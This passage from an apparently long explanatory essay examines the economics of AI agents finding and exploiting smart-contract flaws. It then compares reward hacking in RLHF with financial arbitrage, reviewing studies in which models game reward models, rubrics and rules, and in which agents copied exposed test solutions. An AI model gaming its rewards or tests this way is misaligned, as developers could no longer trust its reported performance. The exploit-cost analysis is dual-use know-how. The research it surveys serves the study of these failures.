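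The gap also grows over time if both sides spend their earnings on more searches. A $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more searches, and the bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

These break-even values are probably somewhat low, because the calculation assumes that one side always finds the flaw. If each side independently finds it 54% of the time and pays $3.59 per contract, the values rise to about $9,100 and $91,000. The tenfold difference remains because it comes entirely from the size of the bounty.

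A contract's owner has a much stronger incentive to look for flaws than a bounty hunter does. An owner who checks the code before releasing it isn't racing anyone to find the flaw, and protects the full amount. With the original figures, the check pays for itself once the contract will hold more than $3,000, if someone would otherwise exploit the flaw and fixing it costs little. The defender's disadvantage therefore mainly affects contracts whose owners haven't checked them.

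Speed matters too. About half of the flaws that Gervais and Zhou could date had existed for more than 24 days before anyone exploited them. They estimate that o3-pro would have had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attacker if it had started immediately, but only 21% if it had started a week late.

### A search of new contracts

Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw. Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly by running GPT-5 on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two flaws, about one per 1,400 contracts. Each flaw cost $1,738 to find, and the exploits, all tested in simulation, yielded an average of $1,847, for a profit of $109 each.

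This is very close to the break-even point, and two flaws are too few to show whether a larger search would make or lose money. From this sample, the true cost per flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. The search would have lost money if it had found only the larger exploit, which was worth about $2,500. The same exploit would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when traders had more money in the market for that token.

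Neither flaw stayed available for long. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money the first flaw had put at risk and returned it to its owners. Four days after GPT-5 found the second flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Over a year, the share of these contracts that the best models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, and the simulated gains rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling about every 1.3 months. But two contracts accounted for 92% of the gains, so the doubling time depends heavily on when models first managed to exploit those two. The gain from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and the code's complexity made no clear difference.

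The cost of an exploit fell as well. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%, separate from the general fall in computing prices. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the break-even value would drop from $1,738 to about $520. The actual drop may be smaller, because the token figures cover only successful exploits, while most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

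A lower break-even value could expose many small contracts at once. Xiao and colleagues excluded from their search contracts with less than $1,000 available for trading, which made up 88% of the 23,500 that otherwise qualified. At a break-even value of $520, some of those would be worth searching too, even though their code had not changed.

### How far agents had come by mid-2026

On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting flaws. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Most of the flaws came from public auditing competitions, in which people search new code for mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the test and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

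*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used a stricter test, made up of 22 real attacks that took place after all the tested models were released, so no model could have read about them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them succeeded. The agents had to collect the necessary data from the blockchain, obtain the tokens for the attack and make a profit, all without hints. On this evidence, p was much lower in practice than the EVMbench scores implied, and the break-even value was correspondingly higher.

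Peng and colleagues ran their tests in late February and early March 2026, and models have since become much better at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. On ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, it produced 157 working attacks that used the intended weaknesses, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models available to Peng and colleagues. ExploitGym covers ordinary software, so it doesn't show how many of the 22 smart contracts the newer model could exploit.

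*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2026. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on exploitation at $2.39 per contract. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37. The researchers told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, and some of the attacks were old enough to appear in training data. The costs therefore apply to turning a known flaw into an exploit. An attacker searching unfamiliar contracts also has to pay for checking those with no usable flaw.

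### Whether defenders have kept pace

Agents were worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them. To pass, a repair had to stop the attack without interfering with legitimate transactions. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 scored 23.4% on repairs, even though the researchers gave it the location of the flaw and a record of the real attack. It stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but about half of those repairs also interfered with legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of attacks, but nearly all of its repairs interfered with legitimate transactions, so it passed only 1.1% of the time.

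Contract code can't be changed once it is on the blockchain unless the developers built in a way to replace it, so many contracts can't be repaired. Of the 541 cases that Huang, Jiang and colleagues collected, only 94 were suitable for the repair test. Most of the others had code that couldn't be changed, and the rest lacked the data needed to check a repair. Even when the code can be replaced, someone has to reach the developers first. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one of their two flawed contracts and found no way to contact the developers of the other.

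Defenders can search first. If an agent finds a flaw before release, the developers can fix it while the contract holds no funds, and they can delay the release if a repair fails. Peng and colleagues recommend using AI checks as a first filter and having people look for flaws that depend on what a particular contract is supposed to do. In the version of EVMbench they describe, extra context from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Developers should be well placed to provide such context because they know what they intended.

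Losses from real attacks don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports figures from Immunefi, a company that runs bounty programmes. Attackers took $8.84 billion in 377 incidents in the first 11 months of 2026. But $7.3 billion came from stolen keys and breaches of other infrastructure, which leaves about $1.5 billion for everything else, including flaws in contract code. Researchers found 37 critical flaws in November, with help from AI.

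When defenders can't repair a contract, they can still reduce what an attacker would gain. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that a piece of cryptography behind several privacy tools was no longer secure. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that one of these tools, Tornado Cash, held about $491 million in contracts that nobody can change. The researchers didn't reveal the weakness or the cost of an attack, but one of them, Justin Drake, saw a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash for far less than it held. An attacker no longer has to search thousands of contracts for a target, so the remaining protection is the cost of working out the attack and running it. The foundation couldn't raise that cost, but it advised users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks, which would leave less to steal.

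## Where the comparison between markets and reward models breaks down

A flaw in a reward model resembles a mispricing. The score or price differs from the value it should represent, and a training algorithm or trader can exploit the difference. The KL penalty, the resources needed for search and the chance of detection correspond to trading costs, borrowing fees and risk. The resemblance is much weaker once exploitation begins.

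### Whether exploiting a flaw uses it up

Trading on a mispricing uses up the profit. Suppose a share is worth $100 but sells for $90, each million dollars of buying raises the price by $1, and trading costs $2 a share. Buying stops being profitable after $8 million, when the price reaches $98. The mispricing shrinks to the size of the trading cost and stays there.

A fixed reward model doesn't adjust in this way. If it overrates an answer by 3 points, it overrates the millionth copy by as much as the first. Under GRPO, the exploit's advantage falls to zero once every answer in a group uses it, but this only stops the policy from changing further. An honest answer in the group would still score 3 points less, and training would make such answers rarer.

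Traders can also exploit some market gaps repeatedly. For example, the gaps that high-frequency traders race to exploit reopen whenever a price jumps. Such gaps are exceptions among mispricings, but every flaw in a fixed reward model can be exploited repeatedly.

### Retraining as price correction

The nearest equivalent of a price correction is to collect new preferences on the optimized policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. If people dislike the exploit, the new reward model should score it lower. A market trade that exploits an error also helps correct it, whereas in training the developer has to pay for the correction separately and can put it off.

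Gao and colleagues extend their reinforcement learning curve, R = d(a − b·ln d), to repeated retraining. Here R is the true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k to the true reward. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. In the formula, retraining leaves the a term unchanged, so it does not reduce regressional Goodhart, the loss from selecting on noise.

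The table uses the earlier illustrative coefficients, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

| Rounds | True reward at 55 nats | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 55 nats | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 218 nats | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 874 nats | 2.96 |

By this formula, the peak rises in proportion to the number of rounds, which cannot continue indefinitely. Every new round starts near d = 0, on the steepest part of the curve, where the formula is unreliable. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail after some number of rounds, but they did not test how many.

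### Experiments with repeated retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

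Part of the improvement came from having more data. The best reward models learned from all the comparisons collected so far, about 4,000 by the last round. By Aouad and colleagues' bound, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 9% if every answer is relevant to every prompt. But that bound assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare, and retraining uses it indirectly by following the policy. In the experiment, reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the original one, so comparisons that cover the policy's current answers evidently help.

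Results also depended on where each round started, and restarting from the original model was most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula also assumes that the policy continues from round to round, but it divides the distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for the policy to pass its peak before the next retraining.

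A developer can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these to the preference data, each as the worse answer in a pair, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the method took three times as much computation. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against adversarially trained reward models also tend to drift less from the reference policy.

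This is the most successful example of retraining as price correction, but it covers only flaws that one kind of attack can find, and that attack would miss an answer that both reward models overrate.

Retraining worked less well in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, collected examples of 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and added about 15,000 corrective comparisons to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before on ordinary test data (78.6%, up from 78.5%). Training against it again improved the replies at first and then made them worse, and most of the habits that developed were new.

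Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 answers and could add one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model then applied all current penalties to every answer. The final score on an outside counselling benchmark was 3.80, compared with 3.37 for the reward model alone. This is closer to how a market corrects prices, because the correction happens while the exploitation is still happening. But the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, and it drops a penalty once the habit disappears from the sample, even though the reward model still rewards it.

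Repairs may reduce the value of exploits more than their number. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model attack grading rubrics with answers that were as useless as possible but still scored well. The average exploit scored 0.43 points higher than an honest answer before repair and 0.01 points higher after it. At β = 0.04, a 0.43-point lead multiplies an exploit's odds by about 47,000, while a 0.01-point lead multiplies them by only 1.3. The attacker still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after a first repair made during training. The fall in the average lead somewhat overstates the improvement, because Dai and colleagues kept a repaired rubric only if a new attack gained a smaller lead against it.

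In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in simulated systems of rules. After each round of training, they added a rule against every loophole the model had just used. They continued for 100 rounds in five systems. The model's best scores mostly came early, but it kept finding loopholes to the end, and some later ones were old loopholes reworded to comply with the new rules. The count of loopholes is approximate because both the simulator and the judge were language models.

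### Risk and competition

Many limits to arbitrage exist because traders can run out of money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, for example, clients withdraw their money just when the mispricing is largest. A policy in training has no capital to lose. If an exploit fails in one batch, training makes it somewhat rarer, but the next batch is as large as before.

Suppose a trade gains $3 million half the time and loses $2 million otherwise. It makes $500,000 on average, but a fund with $4 million might refuse it, because two losses in a row would wipe the fund out. Training that follows the average reward would reinforce an exploit with the same odds and payoffs. So risk, which can explain why mispricings persist, does little to explain why a policy would leave a flaw unexploited.

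A training run can still fail badly. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policies carried over from one round to the next lost much of the variety in their answers, which left little for further training to improve. But the developer bears that loss and can return to a saved copy of the model. The risk of bankruptcy discourages a trader, whereas the risk of collapse has no effect on whether the algorithm reinforces the exploit.

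Traders also compete, so they keep discoveries secret, and each may wait to act because the others have not yet acted. In a training run, all answers come from the same weights, so a discovery on one prompt can quickly spread to other prompts. When Baldo and colleagues trained without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run on creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

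Discoveries spread less easily between reward models than in markets. Bukharin and colleagues found that one reward model could give a high score to responses that repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation, but attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others. Replacing a reward model can therefore make an exploit ineffective even if the policy has retained it, though the replacement will probably have flaws of its own.

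### Who sets the costs

No single party controls the cost of exploiting a mispricing. Share lenders set borrowing fees, exchanges set trading rules, regulators set capital requirements, and clients decide whether to withdraw their money. A developer, by contrast, chooses the KL penalty and can change it during a run. Ackermann and colleagues tried lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference policy. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as the reference resets described earlier, although in theory both have the same optimum. So how a developer lowers the penalty matters, as well as its final level.

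The developer can often remove the flaw too. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on a mix of tasks, reports that agents in one early run copied solutions left exposed in the training environment. They did this in 12% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. A trader who finds a mispricing can only trade on it, although an exchange or a regulator can sometimes change the rule that causes it.

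Developers have less control over the cost of search, because the price of computing depends on chip makers, cloud companies and other researchers.

Friction is also usually undesirable in markets but useful in training. High trading costs keep prices wrong, so anyone who wants accurate prices should usually want lower costs. In training, friction protects the true objective by keeping the policy away from flaws in the reward model, although too much also prevents useful learning. Developers have reason to want less friction when they test a reward model, because an easy search reveals flaws before the policy can exploit them in training. Dai and colleagues kept testing and training separate by never training the final model on the attacker's answers.

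### How much the comparison can support

The comparison with finance is strongest when it draws on regulatory arbitrage, in which firms arrange their business to take advantage of gaps in the rules. Wang and Huang liken this to the cycle of repairing a reward model and finding new exploits. Using a gap doesn't close it, so the regulator has to rewrite the rule, and firms then look for another gap. This version avoids the main problem with comparing a reward model to a price, and it fits the experiments in which new exploits replaced the old ones.

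The strongest objection to the comparison is that what markets and reward models share is too general. Any costly activity, whether arbitrage, burglary or mining, is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost. The theory of arbitrage also explains how trading changes prices and how losses drive traders out, but neither process occurs in a fixed reward model. We therefore can't estimate how long a flaw in a reward model will remain unused from the two months that the Palm mispricing lasted, or from the years that Royal Dutch and Shell shares stayed mispriced relative to each other.

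The objection is convincing about timing, but the break-even condition still gives useful warnings. One is that a margin can disappear for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Banking rules meant to prevent another crisis raised the cost of exploiting gaps in covered interest parity. Conversely, DAPO dropped the KL penalty so that models could learn to write long chains of reasoning, which also removed a deterrent to exploiting any flaw in the reward.

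Knowledge of an exploit also outlasts the conditions that made it profitable. Traders who have read about a pattern can return to it when costs fall, and the coding model that had stopped cheating under a corrected reward resumed much faster than it had first learned to cheat. Unlike markets, developers can restart from a copy of the model saved before it learned the exploit. This works only if the data they use afterwards is also free of the exploit, because a few examples can teach it to the model, as in the arithmetic-puzzle experiment.
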